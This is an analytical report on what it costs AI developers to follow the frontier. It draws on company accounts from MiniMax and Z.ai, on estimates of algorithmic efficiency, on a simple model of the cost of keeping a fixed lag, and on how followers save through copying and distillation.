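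The periods these totals cover are also doubtful. Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company accounts puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, about the same as Denain and Wu's total for a full year. It puts Z.ai's at $183 million for the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million of their total for the half-year before. If the true annual totals were higher, final runs took an even smaller share.

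The shares measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail and need debugging, than during a final run, so final runs account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the cost.

If DeepSeek divided its spending in a similar way, V3's final run would imply research compute of $25 million to $58 million. The year's total would be higher, because DeepSeek also released other models.

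### Spreading the price of chips over their working life

Before MiniMax and Z.ai published their accounts, researchers had to build up most costs from the hardware. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, charged each final run for the value that its chips lost while the run was using them. Chips lose value because newer ones do more computing per dollar. On the paper's assumptions, a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year. For a run that lasts a few months, the method comes down to:

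amortised cost ≈ value of one chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the chip is losing value when the run begins. Over a full year the chip loses 28% of its value, rather than 32%, because the rate applies to what remains as that value shrinks. The chip's value includes its share of the servers and network. Cottier and colleagues then added the cost of electricity.

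If hardware is counted by the value it loses during a run, GPT-4's final run cost $40 million, although the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million by the same method. DeepSeek-V3's run would cost about $3.3 million before electricity, at $32,000 per chip. Renting the cluster for that run would cost $5.6 million, and buying it would cost $66 million.

Cottier and colleagues also priced the runs at cloud rental rates, which roughly doubled the estimates on average. They considered the rental figures too high for leading developers, which mostly own their chips or negotiate private deals. With either method, the cost of the largest runs had been growing about 2.4-fold a year.

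Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, including experiments and staff. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, computing hardware for 47% to 64%, and energy for 2% to 6%. The staff figures are rough because they are based on the number of people credited on each paper, which was 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini Ultra, and on assumptions about their pay and how much of their time they spent on the model. Much of the pay was in company shares, and without these the staff portion falls to between 19% and 33%.

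Newer evidence suggests that Cottier and colleagues allowed too little for experiments. Based partly on GPT-3 and other early models, they assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. In Denain and Wu's data, the cost of a year's research compute ranged from 4.4 times that of the final runs at MiniMax to more than ten times at OpenAI. Part of the difference is that a company's yearly total includes basic research and projects that never become products, which a follower also has to pay for.

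### What companies spend in a year

Epoch AI's breakdown of company accounts shows how research compute compares with other expenses.

| Expense | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Serving users | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
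| Staff | $2.9 billion (30%), including other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The Anthropic column is speculative. Epoch AI derived it from press reports of the company's optimistic projections in December 2025, and could not separate staff costs from other costs. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the documents they published when they went public.

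For every dollar of research compute, MiniMax spent 34 cents on staff and Z.ai spent 39 cents. Staff therefore made up 25% to 28% of spending on staff and research compute, slightly less than Cottier and colleagues found. Much of the difference comes from the method. MiniMax and Z.ai rent most of their chips, and using rental rates would double Cottier and colleagues' computing costs and lower their range for staff to 17% to 32%.

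These ratios give a rough way to get from final runs to a whole programme:

programme cost ≈ cost of final runs ÷ their share of research compute × (1 + staff cost per dollar of research compute)

The result is about six times the cost of the final runs for MiniMax and 11 times for Z.ai. These multiples exclude data costs, which the accounts do not show separately, but include the cost of staff who do no research.

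MiniMax's spending on research and development has since risen to $253 million in 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026). In the first half of 2026 alone, the company spent $297 million, 2.4 times as much as in the same months of 2025, according to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The company attributed that rise mainly to cloud computing for training.

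Z.ai's research and development cost 3.18 billion yuan (about $440 million) in 2025, according to Quartr's summary *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company*, which uses the company's former name. In the first half of 2026 it cost 2.13 billion yuan ($317 million), a third more than a year earlier, according to the company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

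| January to June 2026 | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $117 million | $142 million |
| Research and development | $297 million | $317 million |
| Pay for all staff | $69 million | $72 million |
| Cost of sales, mainly serving users | $96 million | $104 million |

Research and development expenses are the closest public measure of programme cost. In early 2026, MiniMax was spending about $600 million a year on R&D and Z.ai about $630 million. Z.ai's figure is more informative because its GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were the strongest open-weight models on the cyber tests of mid-2026, four to seven months behind the frontier, and because MiniMax spends part of its budget on video. A more efficient company might manage with less, so neither figure is a proven minimum.

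A company's reported loss can be a poor guide to its costs. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a loss of $1.87 billion for 2025, but most of this was an accounting loss on preferred shares held by investors. As those shares rose in value, MiniMax had to record a larger liability, although it paid out no cash. Without this and two smaller items, the loss was $251 million. Adjusted in the same way, MiniMax's losses from 2022 to 2025 total $596 million, which is roughly what it needed beyond its revenue to get that far. It lost another $293 million in the first half of 2026.

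Dividing a programme's cost among individual models is partly arbitrary. Z.ai released six versions of its main model in about 11 months. The last, GLM-5.3, has the same architecture and number of parameters as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai made it by scaling up post-training for one month. The cost of GLM-5.3 could include only that month's work, that month plus all the training behind GLM-5.2, or a sixth of the year's research. Denain and Wu counted the cost of each base model only once to avoid double counting.

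### Renting and owning chips

MiniMax rented all its research compute in the period Denain and Wu studied, and Z.ai rented most of its own. DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centres. When a developer rents, the chips' owner bears the risk that they lose value faster than expected.

If SemiAnalysis's estimates for servers and operation both refer to all 50,000 chips, each chip costs about $51,000 to buy and run. The same money would rent a chip at $2 an hour for about 25,000 hours, or nearly three years of constant use. By this rough comparison, owning is cheaper for a developer that keeps its chips busy for longer than that, and renting is cheaper for one that needs a large cluster for only a few months.

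A follower that spends $500 million a year renting chips at $2 an hour each can keep about 28,500 of them in constant use. Buying that many at SemiAnalysis's average price would cost about $900 million before electricity, buildings and repairs. So a company that can afford to rent this computing power for a year may be unable to buy it.

Capital expenditure can be a misleading measure of how much computing a company uses. Z.ai's fell by 84% in 2025, to 75 million yuan, while its research spending rose by 45%. In 2024 the company mainly leased equipment, which counted as capital expenditure, but in 2025 it mainly bought computing as a service, which did not. In the first half of 2026 capital expenditure rose to 391 million yuan, mainly because Z.ai bought a company that owned a large amount of property and equipment.

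MiniMax has also begun to own more, and its property and equipment grew from $1.6 million to $75 million in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, an item in its accounts that includes advance payments grew from $17 million to $266 million, although the amount it owed suppliers also rose by $112 million. A follower may therefore need considerably more cash in a given year than it records as research expenses.

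### When a follower can avoid the cost of serving users

A follower doesn't have to run its models for the public. It can publish the weights and let hosting companies run the models, or sell copies that customers run on their own machines. A government that wants a model only for its own staff needs far fewer chips to run it than a company with millions of users.

Z.ai's accounts show that it spent only $9 million on computing to serve users in the first half of 2025, when 85% of its revenue came from models running on customers' own systems. A year later, 87% of its revenue came from its cloud service. Revenue had grown fivefold, but the cost of sales had grown more than sevenfold, mainly because of computing fees.

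Some of the same kind of computing is unavoidable, because the answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning count as research compute.

A developer that avoids customers also gives up the revenue they bring. In early 2026, MiniMax and Z.ai both charged more for their services than the services cost to provide, so serving users slightly reduced the amount they needed from investors. The surplus covered 7% of research and development costs at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai.

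## Why matching an old model gets cheaper while keeping pace gets dearer

Z.ai and MiniMax each spend about $600 million a year on research and development. Whether that will be enough next year depends on what they are trying to match. Matching a fixed capability, such as the level GPT-4 reached in 2023, gets cheaper every year. Staying a fixed time behind the best models, such as one year, means matching a better model each year, so it can get more expensive even while each model becomes cheaper to reproduce.

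*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives examples of how the cost of matching an old model falls. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price. But a developer that wanted to stay two years behind OpenAI had to match GPT-4, rather than GPT-3, by 2025.

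### Chips, algorithms and data

Pilz and colleagues describe how money becomes performance in two steps:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into FLOP and depends on the price and speed of chips. The function f_a converts FLOP into performance and depends on how good the training method is. When either improves, a given capability costs less.

AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but renters don't always benefit. The hourly price of renting a given chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause is heavy buying by Anthropic and OpenAI, so leaders' spending can raise a follower's costs. If better methods cut the FLOP needed for some capability to a third within a year, the cost of reaching it falls 3.9-fold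 with chips that are 30% more cost-effective, but only 2.3-fold for a renter who pays 30% more per hour for the same chips.

The training method includes the data as well as the algorithm. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the two in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of these recipes and collections, then scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The 2019 collection held only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The people who compiled the newer collections started from far more of the internet and trained a classifier to pick out the text that most improves a model.

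Followers can download these collections, so much of this gain costs them nothing. But Patel and Han warn that careful selection may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that experiments with small models can't measure.

### How fast training becomes more efficient

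The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed more than 200 language model evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months). Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reconstructed progress over the same period from their own experiments and got a somewhat slower rate.

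Both studies cover only pre-training and end before reasoning models appeared. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each score on the Intelligence Index, Scher found the least compute any developer had used to reach it and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median decline across score levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the better-documented levels was 57-fold.

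| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small-scale pre-training, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Scher | Least compute needed for a given score, 2023–2025 | 16-fold or 57-fold |

Scher's method measures how fast the compute needed to reach a given score falls, which is what matters to a follower, but the results vary widely. At one score level the compute needed fell twofold a year, and at another almost 30,000-fold. A critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result by making later models look efficient. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold a year and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. Other objections are harder to answer. Newer models may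 be better tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute to answer each question. Even so, the critic's own forecast implied that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, one of the highest-scoring models in the data, would fall 13-fold in one year. Overall, Scher expects a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

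Epoch AI's review *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a 10-fold yearly gain in efficiency for all training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. According to the review, such a high rate is hard to believe. Over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, it would make V3's methods about a million times as efficient, yet the two models are not very different in design. Epoch AI gets a lower rate, two- to fivefold a year, from a more direct comparison of GPT-3 with OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train but scored much better on a test of general knowledge.

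Some of the estimates that show the fastest progress probably include gains from imitation. When a developer trains a small model on a large model's outputs, analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so the saving looks like better software.

### Whether small developers gain as much

Some improvements save a larger proportion of compute in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues express this with a function f(C), where the new method needs C ÷ f(C) of compute to match what the old method achieves with C. Every developer saves the same proportion if f is constant, but large developers save a larger proportion if f rises with C.

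Researchers compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Smaller changes, such as better ways to encode the position of a word, gave about the same saving at every size they tested. Extrapolating to the scale of notable models in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, they estimated that efficiency had improved 3,360-fold since 2012. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data explained 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may have been only 20-fold, which is less than chips improved over a decade.

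The largest experiments used under 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Epoch AI calls the extrapolation to frontier scale heroic. If the result is right, it matters a great deal for a university group but less for the followers in this market. Moonshot, for example, trained Kimi K2.5 with several hundred times as much compute as that 2023 benchmark, so it already gets most of the benefit transformers offer.

A series of identical modern transformers trained with ever more compute seems to become 63% more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs, but shows no yearly progress when measured against an ordinary transformer. A follower trying to match last year's model is trying to match a transformer, so past rates of efficiency gain from better architectures may overstate how much the follower will save. Most of its savings would have to come from data, post-training and what it learns from the leaders.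 The finding also suggests that efficiency gains would slow if developers stopped scaling up.

### The price of use

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of running an AI model to reach a particular benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, reports the same decline as about 47% a quarter since 2023, across five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. The much-quoted 13-fold figure covers what a user pays to run a model that someone else has trained, and excludes the cost of training one.

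The two costs can even move in opposite directions. A developer can train a small model on far more text than would be economical if training were the only expense, because a small model is cheap to run afterwards. Patel and Han think leading developers overtrain in this way by a factor of up to 100. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also cites estimates that the price of use falls 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. So the figure of 13 isn't evidence for Epoch AI's guess of 10 for training, even though the two are close.

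### Spending at the top

The leading AI companies are spending more even as each capability gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* shows that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI spent $16 billion on compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, has testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

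These totals include the cost of serving customers, and research spending has grown less evenly. OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Half of that year's $16 billion is $8 billion, only 1.6 times the $5 billion that Denain and Wu give for its research compute in 2024. If the split stayed the same in 2026, research spending tripled to $25 billion. The cost of the most expensive final training runs has grown more slowly than total budgets. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that it rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or about twofold a year.

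Growth in computing power at the leading AI companies may slow. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI projects $121 billion of compute spending by 2028, which implies growth of only about 1.6-fold a year from 2026. Chip supply also limits growth. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips, of which they probably used 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and their computing power quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would use about 80% within five years.

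### A simple model of a fixed lag

A short formula shows how falling and rising costs combine. It is an illustration, and its inputs are round numbers. Suppose that:

- F is what a leader now spends in a year to develop models
- g is the factor by which that budget grows each year
- a is the factor by which reproducing a given capability gets cheaper each year
- L is the follower's lag in years

L years ago, the leader spent F ÷ g^L. Since then, the cost of reproducing what it built has fallen by a factor of a^L. Therefore:

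cost of matching the frontier of L years ago = F ÷ (g × a)^L

If g and a are both 3, a four-month lag costs 9^(−1/3), or about 48%, of the leader's current budget, and a one-year lag costs about 11%. In the following example, the leader starts out spending $9 billion a year.

| Year | Leader's budget | Cost of matching the leader's year-0 model | Cost of staying one year behind |
|---|---|---|---|
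| 0 | $9 billion | $9 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $27 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| 2 | $81 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

Each year, the cost of matching the old model (third column) falls to a third of what it was, while the cost of staying a year behind the frontier (fourth column) triples. Whether AI development appears to be becoming affordable therefore depends on which of the two columns you look at.

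Other values of g and a change the follower's share of the bill:

| g | a | Four-month lag | One-year lag | Two-year lag | Yearly change in the cost of any fixed lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 55% | 17% | 2.8% | triples |
| 3 | 3 | 48% | 11% | 1.2% | triples |
| 3 | 10 | 32% | 3.3% | 0.1% | triples |
| 4 | 3 | 44% | 8.3% | 0.7% | quadruples |
| 1.6 | 3 | 59% | 21% | 4.3% | rises 60% |
| 1 | 3 | 69% | 33% | 11% | none |
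| 0.5 | 3 | 87% | 67% | 44% | halves |

Faster efficiency gains make it cheaper at any given time to follow the leaders at a fixed lag. But if the rate of those gains, a, stays constant, the growth of that cost depends only on g, the growth rate of the leaders' budgets. The cost then falls only if the leaders cut their budgets.

It could also fall if efficiency gains accelerated. To cancel a tripling of leaders' budgets, *a*, measured over the whole lag, would have to rise by a factor of 3^(1/*L*). For a one-year lag, it would have to triple, from 3 to 9. For a four-month lag, it would have to rise 27-fold, because the follower has only four months of progress to draw on.

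If g changes over time, the follower's cost depends on what the leader spent L years ago. The costs of a company one year behind would keep rising for a year after the leaders stopped raising their budgets.

### Wider access and better performance

Pilz and colleagues call the fall in the cost of a given capability the access effect, because it lets more developers reach that capability over time. The same progress also lets a fixed budget buy a better model, which is the performance effect. The largest spenders also get better models for their money, so they keep reaching new capabilities first while older ones spread.

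Suppose a leader spends $1 billion to first reach some capability. A developer with $1 million can reproduce it once costs have fallen a thousandfold. By the formula, that takes about 6.3 years if costs fall threefold a year (a = 3) and three years if they fall tenfold (a = 10). If anyone publishes the weights of a model with that capability, the developer no longer has to wait.

For a follower with a yearly budget B, the lag follows from the same equation:

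L = ln(F ÷ B) ÷ ln(g × a)

A follower that spends the same amount every year still builds better models over time, but if g and a are both 3, it falls six months further behind the leader each year. To keep the gap from growing, it has to raise its budget as fast as the leader does.

In some fields performance has a ceiling, and a lead stops mattering once models reach it. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing. A lead matters more in direct competition, such as trading or law, where a slightly better model may win most of the reward. Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone has equal access to improvements. They then relax this assumption because large developers employ many researchers and keep some of their methods secret, which widens the gap.

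### What a programme costs at three lags

Turning the percentages into dollars requires an estimate of F, a leader's budget excluding the cost of serving customers. OpenAI's research compute comes to about $25 billion in 2026 if research still takes half of its compute spending. Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter. Epoch AI's speculative breakdown puts research at about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, and the same share now would be $24 billion. Staff and data cost several billion dollars more, so $30 billion is a reasonable round figure for F.

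The estimates below also assume that g is 3, that a applies to the whole programme, including salaries and failed experiments, and that the follower learns nothing from the leaders' models or methods. Including salaries is generous, because researchers do not get cheaper every year.

| Lag | a = 2 | a = 3 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | $17 billion | $14 billion | $9.7 billion |
| One year | $5.0 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.0 billion |
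| Two years | $830 million | $370 million | $33 million |

The formula fits some real followers fairly well. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Meta's frontier AI group used the equivalent of 996,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, or 57% of OpenAI's 1.74 million. In April 2026, its Muse Spark model was two months behind. If we treat shares of compute as shares of budgets, the formula requires a 69% share for a two-month lag when a is 3, and 57% when a is 10. The match is partly luck, since Meta's true share could be anywhere from about a third to nearly all of OpenAI's total.

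Many Chinese developers and makers of open models have around a tenth of the leaders' compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The formula puts a developer with a tenth of the budget 13 months behind if a is 3, and eight months behind if a is 10. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap has been fairly stable and that this is why the capability gap has been too, as the formula would predict.

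The leanest followers are much closer to the frontier than the formula predicts. Z.ai spends about $630 million a year on research and development, or 2% of $30 billion. At that budget, the formula puts it 14 months behind if a is 10 and 21 months behind if a is 3. On the cyber tests of mid-2026, its models were four to seven months behind. For a six-month lag, a would have to be above 700, far outside every interval given above. Part of the discrepancy may be that the cyber tests understate the lag. If Z.ai was ten months behind, as the private benchmarks suggest for open-weight models, a would have to be about 34, well within Scher's range. Z.ai also concentrates on fewer products than OpenAI, pays lower salaries and learns from the leaders' models, a saving that the formula leaves out.

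Z.ai's budget can therefore serve as a second starting point. If $630 million buys a six-month lag, and the cost changes with the lag as in the formula when g and a are both 3, the result is a low estimate for a follower that can learn from leaders, while the high estimate is for one that can't.

| Lag | Low estimate, from Z.ai's budget | High estimate, from a leader's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | $0.9 billion a year | $14 billion a year |
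| One year | $0.2 billion a year | $3.3 billion a year |
| Two years | $23 million a year | $370 million a year |

For an experienced developer today, the low estimates are probably more accurate, because at least one company has stayed near the frontier on such a budget. The figure for two years is the least certain, since it would barely pay for a competent team. All the estimates are for developers that train their own models. Anyone content to be a year behind can download an open-weight model instead.

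If leaders keep tripling their budgets, every figure in the table will triple within a year or so. Z.ai is again a possible counterexample. Its research and development spending rose by only a third between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. With g and a both at 3, a follower whose budget grows that slowly should fall more than four months further behind each year, but over roughly that period the lag of the best open-weight models on AISI's cyber tests shrank. MiniMax raised its spending 2.4-fold, much closer to the threefold growth the formula implies. Results from one field and a handful of models can't settle whether the cost of keeping pace must triple every year, but Z.ai has so far kept pace with a smaller increase.

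## How much followers save by learning from leaders

Many followers have about a tenth of the leaders' compute, yet the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of only about four months in early 2026. Waiting explains part of how followers stay this close. If leaders' budgets and training efficiency both triple every year, matching the frontier of four months ago costs 48% of a leader's current budget. A follower with a tenth of that budget would still have to cut the cost almost fivefold.

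The size of this unexplained saving depends on the lag and on a, the factor by which a given capability gets cheaper each year:

unexplained saving = compute gap × (g × a)^(−lag in years)

If g, the yearly growth factor of leaders' budgets, is 3 and the compute gap is tenfold, the results are:

| Lag | a = 3 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 4.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Seven months, the average for Chinese models from 2023 to 2025 | 2.8-fold | 1.4-fold |

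Some of the saving comes from having fewer customers rather than from learning from leaders. Followers can put more of their chips into training, as Lambert pointed out in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*. In 2025, research took about half of OpenAI's compute spending and 60% of Anthropic's, but 79% of MiniMax's and 95% of Z.ai's. At those rates, a tenfold gap in total compute is only a five- to eightfold gap in research compute. This lowers the unexplained saving at four months from 4.8-fold to between 2.5-fold and 3.7-fold.

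The gap in chips may also be smaller than outsiders think. In the July 2026 podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand said they believed Chinese laboratories' access to restricted chips, whether smuggled or used in other countries, had grown greatly over the previous six to nine months. If analysts miss some of a follower's chips, they will overestimate its efficiency.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI examined three ways in which a follower could make up the rest. It could invent better methods faster than the leaders do, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models. Ho asked whether each of these helps the follower more than the leader, because a gain that both sides share leaves the gap where it was:

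effective gap = compute gap × (leader's efficiency gain ÷ follower's efficiency gain)

A new method that triples a follower's efficiency shrinks a tenfold gap to 3.3-fold if only the follower benefits, but leaves the gap unchanged if everyone benefits equally.

### Inventing better methods

A shortage of chips gives researchers a strong reason to look for savings. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said in early 2026 that the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on basic research and efficiency (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). A follower can also afford to try an untested design, because a failed run costs it much less than it would cost a leader.

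DeepSeek has produced several such inventions. It developed the training algorithm that compares each attempt with others in its group, and a form of attention that needs less memory. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a newer design for very long texts. At one million tokens, the larger V4 model, V4-Pro, needs 27% as much computation per token as DeepSeek's previous model and 10% as much memory for storing earlier text. This makes the model cheaper to run for customers. It should also make research cheaper, because reinforcement learning requires the model to write millions of answers, some very long.

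But DeepSeek published the design, and the leaders can use it too. Leaders also have advantages as inventors. Testing whether an idea still works in a large model takes a lot of compute, and some inventions, such as the transformer, save a larger share of compute in larger runs. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Modern language models, the laws that predict how performance grows with compute, and reasoning models all came largely from OpenAI and Google. Ho concludes that leaders probably invent faster than followers, in which case invention would widen the gap.

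### Copying the leaders' methods

Methods spread when researchers change jobs, talk to each other or work out from public hints what a competitor must have done. Laboratories may also work on something just because they have learned that it is possible.

Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, well before it published the details. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of the design had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about half the compute.

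Reasoning models spread in a similar way. Several laboratories had their own within months of OpenAI's o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. Ho heard, second-hand, that Anthropic had reproduced OpenAI's method within about two weeks of the announcement. If so, leaders copy each other's methods even faster than followers do.

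There are other reasons to doubt that copying closes a tenfold gap. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run. Economists have found that when other firms in a field raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3%. This suggests that firms benefit modestly from others' research, though it doesn't measure training efficiency.

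Lambert gives more weight to copying. In his view, American laboratories put much of their effort into large advances, while Chinese ones concentrate on catching up, which is cheaper. A Moonshot engineer gave him the same explanation. The leader pays to try ideas that fail, and a follower can skip some of them. This advantage passes Ho's test, because nobody can copy a discovery that has not yet been made.

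Comparing spending on final training runs with total research spending gives a rough idea of how much followers save. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that, for each dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent 1.3 times as much on total research compute as Z.ai and 2.4 times as much as MiniMax. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers the second figure to 1.3 as well. If copying explains the whole difference, it saves followers roughly a quarter to a half of the research compute they would otherwise need. Copying may explain only part of the difference, because OpenAI also pays for basic research unrelated to its next model.

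Followers also copy each other. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* traces several parts of Moonshot's Kimi K3 to DeepSeek, including the memory-saving attention and a way of sharing work evenly among the model's components. Moonshot then improved on some of these parts and published the results. Lambert traces another part of K3 to academic work from late 2024. Laboratories that publish their methods can in effect pool their research budgets, although the leaders can read the same papers and publish less in return.

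### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation in the loose sense, where a student model learns from text written by a stronger teacher, takes three steps:

1. The developer collects a large set of questions and tasks, gives them to the teacher and saves its answers, including any reasoning that the teacher shows.
2. It filters the answers. A program can check a mathematical result or run a piece of code, and the developer discards answers that are wrong, repetitive or badly written.
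3. It fine-tunes the student on what is left, which makes the student more likely to choose the same tokens as the teacher.

For each token, the algorithm reduces this loss:

loss = −log(probability that the student gave to the teacher's token)

The student learns only which token the teacher wrote. Suppose the teacher gave three possible next words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and happened to write the first. Its text contains no sign that the second was also a reasonable choice. In the original, stricter form of distillation, the student learns to match all three probabilities, p, with its own, q:

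loss = sum over all possible tokens of p × log(p ÷ q)

Training a student model on the teacher's probabilities gives it more information per token than training on the teacher's text, but the developer needs access to those probabilities. A developer can always get them from its own models or from open-weight ones, while a closed model's service mainly provides text.

DeepSeek and Moonshot both use the stricter form on their own models. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then merged them into a single student. The student writes an answer, the specialists supply their probabilities for each token, and training brings the student's probabilities closer to theirs. GenAI Assembling reports that Moonshot built K3 similarly from nine in-house teachers, covering three fields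 at three levels of reasoning effort. A Chinese laboratory that mentions "distillation" in a technical report therefore hasn't necessarily used an American model.

DeepSeek's R1 provides the clearest public evidence of what students gain. DeepSeek fine-tuned several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The table shows the results on AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH (easier competition problems) and GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions, on which guessing earns 25%).

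| Model | Parameters in use per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The fine-tuning took very little compute. One pass through the data takes the largest student about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, estimated at six operations per parameter per token, or roughly a four-thousandth of the compute for V3's pre-training. But Alibaba had already paid to pre-train the students, and DeepSeek had paid to train the teacher.

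How much compute a distilled model saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI calculates that the distilled models reached their MATH scores with at most a hundredth of the pre-training compute they would otherwise have needed, but that the saving on GPQA was only several-fold. The smallest distilled model kept most of R1's ability on MATH but little of it on GPQA. A developer that wants one narrow skill can therefore save far more than one that wants a generally capable model.

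The evidence is thinner for broad ability. Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth of the tokens, and therefore with about a sixth of the compute. Its developers used other improvements besides distillation, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper bound on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the large models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse on tests of factual recall. Ho tentatively concludes from such cases that distillation can make a developer several times as efficient across a broad range of tasks.

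Distillation passes Ho's test more clearly than invention or copying does, because a leader can distil its own large models into small ones but has no stronger model to learn from. Some borrowing runs the other way. Gordon reports that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early post-training data for its Inkling model.

### The allegations against Chinese laboratories

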